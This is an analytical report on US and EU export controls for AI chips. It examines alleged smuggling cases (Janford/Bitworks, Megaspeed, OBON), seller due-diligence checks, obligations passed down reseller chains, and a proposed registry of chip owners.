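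Prosecutors allege four exports. The first two involved 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip that is also subject to export controls. Particle.news' *DOJ Charges Four in Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips* reports that these took place between October 2024 and January 2025, and that authorities disrupted attempts to export 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. Tom's Hardware reports that the group received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

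A basic check would have given a seller several reasons to stop. Janford called itself an estate agent but was ordering hundreds of data-centre processors. Property companies do build data centres, so the name alone didn't prove anything was wrong, but the seller could have asked which data centre the chips were for. If Janford had claimed to be an active property business, it would have had trouble giving an example of its work. A search of the restricted lists would probably have been less useful, because the company's owners were using a new business rather than a listed one. The Florida address would have reassured the seller, since a sale inside the United States isn't an export unless the seller knows that the goods are going abroad.

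The weakness in this case was the seller. Raymond founded Bitworks, a distributor of AI hardware in Huntsville, Alabama. Tom's Hardware reports that Bitworks bought the restricted hardware legally and sold it to Janford, and that prosecutors accuse Raymond of being part of the conspiracy. If the prosecutors are right, Bitworks had no interest in checking Janford, and a better KYC procedure there would not have helped.

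A supplier that checked Bitworks would have found a real distributor with an ordinary reason to buy AI chips. Raymond also had a reputation in the industry. Corvex, an AI cloud company, had used him as a consultant and was about to employ him. After the arrests, Corvex told Fortune that it had withdrawn the job offer and had no part in the alleged scheme. To find the problem, a supplier would have had to ask Bitworks who its customers were and then check Janford too.

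Ho and Chen first appeared in court in Florida on 19 November 2025, and Raymond appeared in Alabama. Tom's Hardware puts the maximum penalty at 200 years in prison. Such maximums in the United States usually add up the limits for every count, and courts seldom impose sentences close to them.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a harder case because it operates real data centres, and the dispute is about who controls it and where some of its chips went.

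Megaspeed dates from 2015, when it was called 7Road International and belonged to a Chinese video game developer. The Citizen's *Spies and silicon chips* reports that a company linked to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, acquired and renamed it in early 2023. Nvidia made it an official cloud partner that November, according to a letter on Megaspeed's website described in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Trade records cited in Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* indicate that Megaspeed has since bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from Nvidia. By December 2025 it was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to a Bloomberg report cited in ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026).

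**The ownership record.** A seller that looked up Megaspeed at the end of 2023 would have found an eight-year-old Singaporean company, so a check of its age would have raised no alarm. The seller would also have found that the company's ownership and management had just changed. Khaleej Times reports from the filings that Megaspeed's sole owner was Swiftdata, another Singaporean company, set up in October 2023. Tan Yong Pong became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later. He and a company secretary were the only listed officers of either company.

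Alice Huang's name disappeared from the list of directors that November. AsiaOne reports that she had controlled Megaspeed before transferring her ownership to Swiftdata, but was still Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025, when American and Singaporean officials interviewed her. In February 2026, Singapore barred her from the country for giving inaccurate information to "downplay her role in Megaspeed", according to The Citizen. A seller that relied on the register would have missed the person running the company.

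None of this establishes that Megaspeed was a restricted company, because the public filings trace its ownership only as far as a company in Singapore. US officials have been investigating the ownership structure. Alice Huang's influence is evidence about who controls Megaspeed, but her nationality doesn't establish where the headquarters is.

Megaspeed's accounts were another reason to question the company. Khaleej Times reports that its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. A company with no revenue can't buy billions of dollars of hardware from its earnings, so a seller should ask who is paying. But accounts come out only after the year they cover, so a supplier deciding whether to accept Megaspeed in late 2023 would have had to ask for its financing plans.

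Some of Megaspeed's money appears to have come from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing capacity in South-East Asia. In return, the companies pledged some of their assets to Apex. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged its entire business as security.

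The same person described such prepayments as common between data centres and their customers, which is plausible because they help the operator buy hardware. Chinese companies could also generally rent chips abroad at the time, subject to BIS's later and disputed interpretation of its 2023 rule. Ownership checks can still miss such an arrangement. Apex held no reported shares in Megaspeed, so a search for shareholders would not have found Apex, but a creditor with a claim on all of a subsidiary's assets can have considerable influence over it. Speedmatrix made its pledge in 2024, after Nvidia had accepted Megaspeed as a partner. A seller would have found the pledge only by repeating its check and reading the register of charges as well as the list of shareholders.

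US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips to unauthorised buyers in China. The public evidence includes the gap between Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's later count, which Epoch AI used in its estimate. The gap could mean that chips went to China, or that some were in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not count.

Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Tan, now its chief executive, said in November 2026 that the company had cooperated with Commerce Department inspections and hired an American law firm to verify its compliance, according to Scripps News. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted controlled chips. ABP Live reports that Nvidia's internal inquiry found no evidence of diversion. Nvidia nevertheless put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, the same month that officials inspected Megaspeed's Singapore site. A seller can reasonably stop supplying a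 customer without proof of a violation if its doubts remain unresolved.

Reporters from the news agency AFP later found Megaspeed's Singapore office locked and apparently empty. Neighbours had seen nobody come or go for several months. Speedmatrix's Johor office, in a shopping centre, was also deserted. This would be a striking finding on a supplier's first visit, but it is weak evidence about 2023 or 2024, because the reporters arrived more than a year after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed and the data centres are elsewhere.

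CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* confirms that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, and Reuters reports the same. Some reports from mid-November are therefore out of date in describing Megaspeed as only under investigation; their description of Colette Kress as Nvidia's interim chief executive is also out of date. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is enough to justify a listing but isn't a finding that diversion took place. AsiaOne notes that no authority has found Megaspeed to have broken the rules.

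*Nvidia debuts space supercomputer amid scrutiny of Jensen Huang* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 1 December that two congressional committees were about to question Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, under oath. The committees were also looking into what Nvidia knew about the diversion of its products.

The government can take a long time to list a company it suspects. American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company that June. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months later. Until then, any other supplier that checked Megaspeed's name against the list would have found no match. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC that other agencies had wanted the listing "for months" but that the decision lay with Commerce. The Commerce and Justice departments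 defended their work, saying that Commerce had requested Nvidia's sales records, inspected a site and interviewed people, and that Justice now leads the investigation.

The listing covers Swiftdata, Apex and Megaspeed's Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries. AsiaOne also mentions subsidiaries in Indonesia, Australia and the United States but doesn't include them among the additions. While BIS's rule on affiliates remains suspended, a seller can't assume that its screening software will flag those subsidiaries, so it would have to trace their ownership to Megaspeed.

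### Could the buyer run what it orders?

The seller can also check whether the buyer has, or can get, the electricity, cooling and floor space that BIS's May 2025 guidance tells sellers to look for. This depends less on names and owners than other checks do. The seller can estimate how much power the order will draw and ask for proof that the site can supply it, such as a grid connection agreement or a lease with a data-centre landlord. It should confirm the documents directly with the electricity company or the landlord, since the buyer could have forged them.

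In a large case from March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with sending servers to China through a South-East Asian company that the indictment calls "Company-1". Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Company-1 was OBON, of Bangkok, and that it had bought $2.5 billion of servers, some of which allegedly went to Alibaba. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) notes that US authorities have not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of wrongdoing. Alibaba denies any business with OBON and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*.

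The servers in the alleged scheme contained H200 and B200 chips, according to Fortune (2026). We assume that each server held eight chips, cost $280,000 and drew 10 kilowatts. These are round figures for servers of this generation and don't come from the indictment.

- Number of servers: $2.5 billion ÷ $280,000 ≈ 8,900
- Number of chips: 8,900 × 8 ≈ 71,000
- Power: 8,900 × 10 kilowatts ≈ 90 megawatts, before cooling

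The type of server doesn't change the result much, because more expensive servers also draw more power. If every server cost $400,000 and drew 14 kilowatts, OBON would have bought 6,250 of them and would need 88 megawatts.

Jensen Huang's estimate of construction costs gives a similar answer. He put the price of a complete one-gigawatt data centre, including land, buildings, power and cooling, at $50 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. At that rate, $2.5 billion would pay for a complete 50-megawatt site. But OBON is said to have spent the money on servers alone. If servers account for 60 per cent of the total cost, which is another assumption, $2.5 billion of servers would fill a site of about 83 megawatts, and the buyer would have to spend roughly another $1.7 billion on everything else. A seller could ask for evidence of that spending, such as orders for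 transformers and cooling equipment.

Ninety megawatts is nine times the level at which the May 2025 guidance pointed exporters towards closer scrutiny. Startmag reports that very little is known about OBON, but that it helped launch Siam AI, a Thai cloud company that started with a small data centre in Bangkok. A small data centre couldn't have held 8,900 servers. OBON might have had other sites or rented space from somebody else, but a supplier could have asked it for proof.

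*NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) reported in October that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence over smuggling. In OBON's case, a critic can argue that anyone who had the order book could have found the problem with simple arithmetic. A seller's best answer is that start-ups always order for the size they plan to reach, and that a growth plan is not in itself a red flag.

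That answer is partly convincing. Most companies that rent out AI chips are young, and if one ordered servers only after its building was finished, the building would sit empty until they arrived. Servers can also sit unused for months for innocent reasons. Huang said in Berlin that it takes about four to five months to get a system working after the equipment arrives. If suppliers refused every customer whose plans were larger than its existing premises, they would sell mainly to companies that are already big.

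A supplier can still check a growth plan, however. A company that really intends to install 90 megawatts of servers will have a site, an electricity contract and builders at work, and it will want the servers delivered about as fast as it can switch them on. Prosecutors allege that more than $500 million of servers moved in the scheme between April and mid-May 2025. On the same assumptions, that is about 1,800 servers and 18 megawatts in about six weeks. A supplier could ask where the first of those servers were running before sending more, or agree to deliver them in batches as power became available. A plan with no site should count as an unresolved red flag under BIS's guidance, although some of these shipments came before BIS published the part that deals with data centres.

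Nvidia may also not have been the company best placed to ask. Super Micro built the servers, and prosecutors allege that one of its co-founders and a sales manager took part in the scheme. If so, people inside OBON's immediate supplier wanted the sale to go through, much as prosecutors say happened at Bitworks. Nvidia, one step further from the buyer, told Reuters that it expects its partners to comply strictly "at every level". The Super Micro investigations later led Nvidia to tighten its checks on servers further, according to *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026).

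Under the November 2026 rule, a large Thai order would now need a US licence as well. A week after the rule took effect, Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told Dell, Super Micro and other partners to suspend deliveries of its advanced AI servers to Southeast Asia.

The capacity test doesn't catch small orders. The 400 A100s that prosecutors say Janford's owners exported would fit in 50 servers of eight chips each. Even at 10 kilowatts a server, a high estimate for that older chip, they would need only half a megawatt. Many commercial data centres can rent that much space and power to a tenant, so a front company could truthfully say that it had somewhere to put the chips. It could also show the same lease to five suppliers, and each would find that its own order fitted within the leased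 capacity.

To split a purchase of 8,900 servers into orders of 50, a smuggler would have to place 178 orders. If every order needed a new front, and 30 per cent of fronts passed as in the earlier example, that would take almost 600 attempts. But a front that has passed once can order again, from the same seller or another, so the smuggler would need far fewer attempts. No single seller can add up all the orders. BIS can now do so for much of South-East Asia, using licence applications and the monthly reports on American-owned buyers, but it has no comparable record of buyers in countries where sales need no licence.

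The test also works only if the buyer intends to run the servers itself. A reseller has no data centre to measure, and it can explain an order of any size by saying it has customers waiting. The seller then has to find out who those customers are, or rely on the reseller to check them.

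## Passing the restriction on to resellers and later buyers

Even a seller that checks its buyer well loses control of the chips when that buyer resells them. US law requires later owners, like the original seller, to get a licence for restricted sales. But a reseller outside the US may not know the law, may ignore it, or may believe a customer who lies. Sellers therefore also use contracts with a flow-down duty, under which each buyer agrees to respect the restriction and to demand the same agreement from its own buyer.

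### Two ways to bind a later buyer

The EAR apply to the chip itself, so they bind anyone who holds it, in any country, even if that person has never signed anything. A Polish reseller therefore needs a licence to sell H100s to a Chinese-owned company in Budapest. BIS restated on 31 May 2026 that the headquarters test still applies to such sales, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The EAR also forbid anyone to buy, store, move or service a controlled item they know was exported illegally. An owner who discovers that its servers came from a smuggler can't lawfully sell them on.

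These rules still apply to chips built into a larger product. The EAR's de minimis rule ordinarily exempts some foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American content. Holland & Knight explain that a reexporter can't use this exemption for AI chips if it has reason to know, "at any point in the chain", that the finished product will be put to a data-centre use that the November 2026 rule restricts.

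A contract binds only the companies that sign it, but a seller can use it to demand more than the law requires. The seller can forbid all resale without its consent, ask for the names of a reseller's customers, or reserve the right to inspect their records. It can also act faster than a government. If a reseller refuses to explain where 50 servers went, a seller whose contract allows it can stop deliveries that afternoon, without having to show that anyone broke the law.

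### What the contracts contain

The end-user statement is the declaration of user, site and purpose described in the previous section. When a sale goes through resellers, the final customer signs the statement and each reseller passes it up the chain, so the server builder learns the name of a company it has never dealt with. But the builder gets the document from a reseller, who could have forged it. The builder can call the customer to ask whether it knows about the order, using a number from a public directory rather than the one on the form.

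Sellers also restrict what buyers may do with the goods. A no-resale clause suits a data centre that says it will run the servers itself. Resellers instead usually accept a no-reexport clause, which limits the countries and types of customer they may supply. A permanent ban on resale is hard to impose even on data centres, because they expect to recover some of their costs by selling old servers. Sellers often compromise by allowing resale with their written consent.

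US exporters must already print a warning on the commercial invoice for most controlled goods. In the government's standard wording, the goods "may not be resold, transferred, or otherwise disposed of" to anyone but the authorised recipient without US approval, unless US law otherwise permits it. The buyer doesn't sign this warning. The requirement also covers exports from the United States, so it is less useful for a server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Europe. A company that holds a BIS licence must also tell the other parties in writing about any licence conditions that apply to them.

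Distributors and large resellers usually work under one agreement that covers many orders. It can set the distributor's territory, restrict which resellers it may supply, and require it to impose the same export terms on them. An audit clause lets the supplier, or an accountant acting for it, compare the distributor's purchases with its sales. If a distributor bought 500 servers, sold 430 and has 40 in its warehouse, the supplier can ask about the other 30. An audit can reveal missing stock but not a sale to a front company, because the distributor would have a valid invoice for that sale.

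After the November 2026 rule, Katten advised companies involved with foreign data centres to prohibit restricted-country use and resale in their contracts, with "audit, suspension and termination rights". It also advised lenders to add export-control terms to their loans, including terms that would put a borrower in default. Lenders may be better placed than suppliers to enforce such terms, because a loan lasts for years, while a supplier's business with a data centre can end on delivery. A lender with a claim on the servers also has its own reasons to know where they are. But the lender may itself be a company that the controls are meant to exclude. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary reportedly pledged its whole business to a company owned by Alibaba.

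Older contracts often lack these terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing offtake contracts, in which a customer commits to rent a data centre's capacity, may not give suppliers and operators the information or protection they now need. For example, an operator may have promised its customers confidentiality years before any supplier asked for their names.

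### Why flow-down duties are hard to enforce

Suppose a server builder sells 20 servers to a Dutch distributor. The distributor sells them to a reseller in Warsaw, which sells them to a cloud company in Madrid. Every contract forbids resale to Chinese companies and requires the buyer to put the same term in its own contracts. The Madrid company then sells the servers to a trader in Shenzhen.

Only the Warsaw reseller has a contract with the Madrid company, so normally only the reseller can sue it. The builder could sue the distributor, but the distributor kept its promise by binding the reseller to the restriction, and the reseller kept its own by binding the Madrid company. The reseller has little reason to sue. It has been paid and has lost nothing obvious, and a lawsuit would cost money and reveal to the industry that it supplied a smuggler.

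Better drafting can solve part of this problem. The contract can set a fixed sum for a breach, so the reseller doesn't have to prove a loss. Some legal systems, including England's, also let a contract give an outsider the right to enforce it, so the Warsaw reseller's contract could allow the builder to sue the Madrid company directly. Neither change helps much if the Madrid company was a front with no assets.

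A server builder also has to discover breaches of the restriction, and resellers have a commercial reason to hide their customers' names from it. A reseller's customer list is often its most valuable asset, and a distributor that sees the list can offer those customers a lower price. But many manufacturers of computer equipment get the names through "deal registration" schemes, in which a reseller names the customer early in exchange for a discount or protection from rival bids. A supplier of AI servers could make registration a condition of every sale. Alternatively, an independent auditor could hold the names and release them only during an investigation. This would protect the reseller's business, but the supplier could not check the customer itself.

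Resellers that also do business in China have another reason to resist. Since 2021, Chinese law has allowed companies there to sue anyone who carries out foreign measures that China considers discriminatory. If a reseller turns away a Chinese customer because of a contract that names China, the customer could sue the reseller in a Chinese court.

A seller is usually liable for a later diversion only if it had knowledge of the plan, and the evidence of a plan may be split among several companies. In the example, the builder might know that nobody has ever asked for warranty service on the 20 servers. The distributor might know that the Warsaw reseller's orders have tripled, and the reseller might remember that the Madrid company wanted the boxes left unopened. Someone who knew all three facts would be suspicious, but none of them is alarming alone, so each company can honestly say that it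 saw no red flag it couldn't explain.

The US government can pursue a foreign reseller, but doing so is difficult. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to obtain an indictment and then extradition. They add that tracing chips through a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because investigators would need the company's records and might have to visit its premises. BIS can also threaten to cut off supplies. In the November rule, it said it would consider Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign companies involved in evasion, and import restrictions or new licence requirements for countries that tolerate it. These threats should worry an established distributor that needs more chips next year, but not a company set up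 for a single deal.

No public authority records who owns a chip after each sale. The EAR require companies to keep records of their transactions, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records don't have to include inventory logs. BIS's main inventory requirement for data centres applied to "Data Center Validated End Users", operators that BIS approved in advance to receive chips without a separate licence for every shipment. They had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. National Law Review reports that the November rule, which also gave data centres new duties, abolished this authorisation along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

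### How errors add up along a chain

If each of four sellers in a chain checks its buyer properly 90 per cent of the time, and their lapses are independent, all four will do so in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66 per cent of chains. In the other 34 per cent, at least one seller will not check its buyer properly. That share is smaller when chains are shorter or sellers are more careful.

| How often each seller checks properly | All check, 2 sellers | All check, 4 sellers | All check, 6 sellers |
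|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 53% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 74% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% |

The percentages fall because each seller checks a different buyer. The builder can investigate its Dutch distributor thoroughly and still learn nothing about the company in Madrid. If all four sellers independently investigated the Madrid company, and each had a 90 per cent chance of recognising it as a front, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 times. Real investigations wouldn't be independent, because the sellers would probably read the same company register and forged lease. Even so, a second check on the final buyer adds protection that a perfect check on the distributor can't. This is the main argument for passing the final buyer's name up the chain.

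The sellers' lapses may not be independent either. Careless firms may deal mostly with one another, in which case their lapses fall in the same few chains and more of the other chains are fully checked. With each seller still checking nine times in ten, the share of fully checked chains could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if no two lapses fell in the same chain, to 90 per cent, if the sellers' lapses always fell in the same chains. A higher share isn't necessarily good news, since a smuggler would look for a group of careless firms that supply each other.

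All of these figures describe a typical sale, but a smuggler doesn't choose a seller at random. If 20 of the 200 resellers in a market are careless, an honest customer has a 10 per cent chance of picking a careless one, and no harm follows. A smuggler that approaches ten resellers has about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one that doesn't check. If the industry halves the number of careless resellers to ten, the smuggler's chance falls to about 41 per cent, but it can restore the odds by asking ten more. A smuggler that knows the trade may not need to search, because it can recruit a reseller or start one, and then it makes no difference how careful the others are. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers in the Janford case had the help of their supplier's founder.

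Higher average standards also make large orders harder to hide, because a careless reseller can pass on only as many servers as its own supplier sends. If 20 careless resellers each normally sell ten servers a month, a smuggler who wants 200 servers can buy ten from each, adding one month's normal sales to each reseller's orders. If only five resellers are careless, the smuggler has to buy 40 from each, or four months' sales. A distributor can notice that increase without knowing who the customers are, but during an AI boom it will also see honest resellers whose orders have quadrupled.

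### The duties BIS added in November 2026

The November rule, which restricts the computing power that foreign data centres may provide to Chinese and other restricted companies, also gives suppliers a limited duty to pass its requirements on to recipients. National Law Review explains that a company shipping covered chips without a licence on or after 19 November, the rule's effective date, must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted data-centre use will need BIS's authorisation and that the recipient must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. Katten adds that the notice must be in writing. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), the duty is in section 744.24(e) of the EAR and applies to exporters, reexporters and those who transfer chips within a foreign country.

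That wording means the duty can repeat along the chain. When the Dutch distributor sends unlicensed servers to Warsaw, it has to notify the reseller. When the reseller sends them on to Madrid, it becomes a reexporter and has to notify the cloud company. But each company has to notify only its direct recipient. Neither National Law Review nor Katten describes any duty to confirm that a reseller has notified the next buyer, so the notices can stop at the first reseller that forgets or ignores the duty.

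In some chains, the duty to give notice starts only when the chips leave the United States. A sale inside the country is normally neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country, so a distributor in Alabama that sold chips to a company in Florida wouldn't ordinarily have to give it a notice. The chips in the Janford case allegedly changed hands this way before they left the country. Suppliers also gave no such notice with chips they shipped before 19 November, although Katten says that a change to restricted use needs authorisation even if the current owner wasn't a party to the original shipment. Someone who buys second-hand servers can therefore be bound by the rule without any seller having told them about it.

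The notice will probably be most useful as evidence, because a dishonest operator who received it will find it harder to claim ignorance later. Honest operators may also learn something from it, but the supplier can't use it to find out who is using the chips.

A seller must collect the checks that a data centre makes on its own customers, and must be able to give that information to BIS. A second National Law Review article on the rule (2026) describes these checks as "two layers deep", because they cover the data centre's customers and the owners of those customers. BIS says it included owners to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

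According to Holland & Knight, the restriction also covers a data centre's unrestricted customer if that customer trains AI models for a restricted company or provides models to one. If the Madrid cloud company rents chips to a software firm in Lyon, and the Lyon firm is training a model for a client in Shanghai, the chips may need a licence once the computing power exceeds the rule's threshold. The supplier has to act if it has reason to know about the Shanghai client. But Holland & Knight describe a duty to collect information that specifically covers only the data centre's customers and whoever owns or controls them. A supplier could complete those checks, find that the Lyon firm has French owners, and never learn who the firm works for. Katten therefore suggests asking customers to state what they will use the computing power for, including model training.

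If a data centre can't or won't answer, that is a red flag the seller must resolve before shipping. This is hard on honest operators whose contracts forbid disclosure, because they may have to renegotiate with every customer before they can buy more servers.

A supplier's duty is less clear when it sells to a reseller that hasn't yet found a customer. The information duty concerns a particular foreign data centre, and servers going into a distributor's warehouse may not have one yet. The reseller will owe the duty when it finds a data centre and ships the servers there. Until BIS explains further, a cautious supplier could sell only when the reseller names the site, or require the reseller to collect the data centre's information before releasing the servers. Katten warns that an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" can trigger the licence requirement even in an allied country.

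| Duty | Who owes it | How far down the chain it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Get a licence for a restricted reexport or transfer | Whoever makes the sale or transfer | To every later sale, for as long as the chip remains controlled |
| Give notice of the rule on later changes of use | Each company that ships without a licence | To its direct recipient only; the recipient owes a new notice if it ships the chips on |
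| Collect and keep a data centre's customer checks | Each supplier that needs to show it lacked knowledge | To the data centre's customers and those who own or control them |
| Get authorisation before changing to a restricted use | Whoever owns or operates the hardware | To restricted companies, including those served through another customer |
| Report monthly on licence-free sales to American-owned recipients in the five newly controlled countries | The exporter, reexporter or transferor | To the final recipient and any additional end users |

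Morrison Foerster confirms that whichever company exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file the monthly reports, so a reseller in Malaysia may have to file them too. None of these duties requires a supplier to check whether the data centre still has the servers a year after delivery. National Law Review nevertheless advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures can identify changes of use after delivery. The advice is sensible, but a supplier with no audit clause in its contract may have no way to detect such changes.

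### The European Union's clause against resale to Russia

Unlike the United States, the European Union requires a clause restricting resale in some export contracts. The requirement is in Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main set of trade sanctions against Russia, and has applied since 20 March 2024. It covers aviation goods, firearms and a list of "common high priority items" that Russia needs for its weapons, including processors and other integrated circuits. A European company that exports these goods outside the EU must forbid the buyer, by contract, to reexport them to Russia or for use there, unless the sale is to a listed partner country, such as the United States or Japan.

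The contract must contain adequate remedies for a breach, and an exporter that learns of a breach must report it to its national authority. The European Commission has published a model clause that exporters can copy. Under it, the buyer also agrees to use its "best efforts" to stop later resellers from defeating the ban, and to maintain a system for detecting those that do. If the buyer breaks the agreement, the exporter can end the contract and claim a percentage of its value as a penalty.

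The EU needs the clause more than the United States would. EU sanctions bind companies and people within the EU's jurisdiction, but generally not a Turkish company that sells goods from Istanbul to Moscow, so the clause gives that company a duty it wouldn't otherwise have. The United States already claims that its law binds a Turkish company that sells an H100 to Russia, so an American version would add little to the company's legal duties. It would mainly give suppliers a standard right to information and a quick way to end the relationship. It would also protect careful suppliers from losing business, because a reseller that disliked the terms would find the same ones at other suppliers.

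Like other flow-down duties, the European clause gets weaker with each resale. The exporter has a contract only with the first foreign buyer. The law doesn't require that buyer to put a matching ban in its own contracts, and the model clause commits the buyer only to best efforts. A buyer that intends to supply Russia can sign the clause and ignore it, as smugglers do with end-use declarations.

There is little public evidence of how much the clause has reduced sales to Russia. Trade figures can't easily settle the question, because other measures began at about the same time. In December 2023, the United States threatened to penalise foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military suppliers, and banks in Turkey and China then became much more cautious. A fall in reexports during 2024 could reflect those payment problems rather than contract terms. Since 26 December 2024, the EU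 has also required companies that sell the high-priority items to assess the risk that their goods will reach Russia and adopt procedures to reduce it. This suggests that European governments didn't think a promise from the first buyer was enough.

### Registering owners and resales

A government could also keep its own record of who owns each chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS registry of serial numbers and owners, ideally covering both exports from the United States and later reexports between foreign countries. BIS could use it to choose chips for spot checks, and to look for inconsistencies and patterns of diversion in companies' reports.

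A full chip registry would require the chip designer or server builder to enter each serial number at the first sale. Every later seller would have to record the new owner and location before handing over the goods. Another version would require only a notice of each resale or move, perhaps as a condition of exempting companies with a good compliance record from licensing.

The registry would be most immediately useful when a server turned up in the wrong place. If officials found one of the 20 servers from the Madrid example in Shenzhen today, they would have to ask the builder who bought it, then seek records from the companies in the Netherlands, Poland and Spain in turn. Any of these companies could refuse or delay, and some might have closed. With a registry, officials could type in the serial number and see that the last recorded owner was in Madrid. That company would then have to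 produce the server or explain its absence.

The registry would be much less useful for discovering a diversion nobody had noticed. The Madrid company wouldn't record its sale to Shenzhen, so the entry would continue to show the server in Madrid. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that smugglers can move an identifying number from one chip to another. BIS would still have to inspect some of the hardware, or check its location electronically, to verify the entries.

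Storing the data should be fairly cheap. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026. If all of that had come from eight-chip servers at $280,000 each, the round figure used earlier for the OBON estimate, Nvidia would have sold about 318,000 servers. Four sales for each server would create about 1.3 million entries a quarter, which is a modest database. Even that estimate is high, because Nvidia also sells networking equipment and many of its chips stay in the United States. Checking entries would cost more. If officials examined 1 per cent of them and spent an hour on each, they would need about 12,700 hours a quarter, or roughly 26 full-time staff. An hour would cover a document check and a telephone call, but not a visit to a data centre.

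Even that would be a burden for BIS. Avellar and Grunewald say the agency has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and they think the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for it in the 2027 financial year wouldn't fully cover what it needs. Companies would also have to pay for their part of the work. Large distributors already scan serial numbers, but a small reseller might have to change how it runs its warehouse.

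A more serious objection is that a complete registry would show how much computing power every cloud company has and where it is, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know. BIS already holds some sensitive information of this kind, and Avellar and Grunewald note that the government keeps export filings confidential for commercial and national-security reasons. A registry could reduce the risk of exposure further by storing owners' names separately from serial numbers and letting officials connect them only when they had a reason to look up a particular chip. But officials could then no longer search the whole registry for suspicious patterns.

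Foreign governments may also object to an American registry of reexports, because it would list purchases by companies in countries such as France, India or Brazil, often from sellers in the same country. Avellar and Grunewald accept that the registry would need help from foreign governments and reexporters, and that this may not be feasible everywhere. Local privacy or secrecy laws could stop even a willing company from supplying buyers' names. The United States could make registration a condition of buying new chips. This would be most effective with large companies that buy every year and least effective with small traders, who are the most important to record.

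BIS could start with the monthly reports it now receives on American-owned buyers in the five countries, which already contain much of what a registry needs. But National Law Review's list of the required contents doesn't include serial numbers, so BIS can't match a server that is found in Shenzhen to a particular report. Adding serial numbers would be a small change for sellers that already record them. BIS could also require inventory logs from more data centres, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, to give inspectors an up-to-date list to check against.

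A registry limited to a few countries would push some smuggling to places where nobody had to register, but it would still make smuggling harder in the countries it covered. A company there that wanted to divert registered chips would have to record a false sale or pretend it still had them, and either way the registry would list its name with the chips' serial numbers.

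## Tracing shipments through third countries

No government registers the owner of every AI chip, so an investigator tracing a server has to follow the documents from its sale and shipment. Some of these come from carriers, customs offices and warehouses, so the investigator doesn't have to rely entirely on the buyer. But smugglers can falsify documents, and prosecutors in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore allege that several did.

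### The documents behind a lawful shipment

Suppose a server builder in California sells 40 servers to a reseller in Singapore, which is buying them for a cloud company in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. The cloud company sends a purchase order to the reseller. The reseller sends its own order to the builder and passes on the cloud company's end-user statement, which names a data centre in Johor. The builder then issues a commercial invoice and a packing list.

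Before the servers leave the United States, the builder or its freight forwarder must file Electronic Export Information (EEI) through the Automated Export System, a government database. The filing lists the product, its value, the consignee (the party due to receive the goods) and the country of final destination. The system returns a transaction number as proof of filing. The servers travel under an air waybill, which describes the cargo and names the sender and recipient, or under a bill of lading if they go by sea. When they arrive in Johor, the data centre's staff sign a receiving report and add the serial numbers to an inventory log.

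| Document | Who produces it | Who else usually has it | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer | Seller | Goods ordered and price |
| End-user statement | End user | Reseller, seller | Declared user, site and purpose |
| Invoice and packing list | Seller | Buyer, forwarder, customs | Goods sold and packed |
| EEI filing | Exporter or its forwarder | BIS, the Census Bureau, US customs | Declared goods, value, consignee and destination |
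| Air waybill or bill of lading | Carrier or forwarder | Sender, recipient | Cargo accepted and where the carrier must deliver it |
| Tracking data | Carrier | Sender, recipient | Where the cargo travelled |
| Receiving report and inventory log | Warehouse or data centre | Often nobody | Units that arrived |

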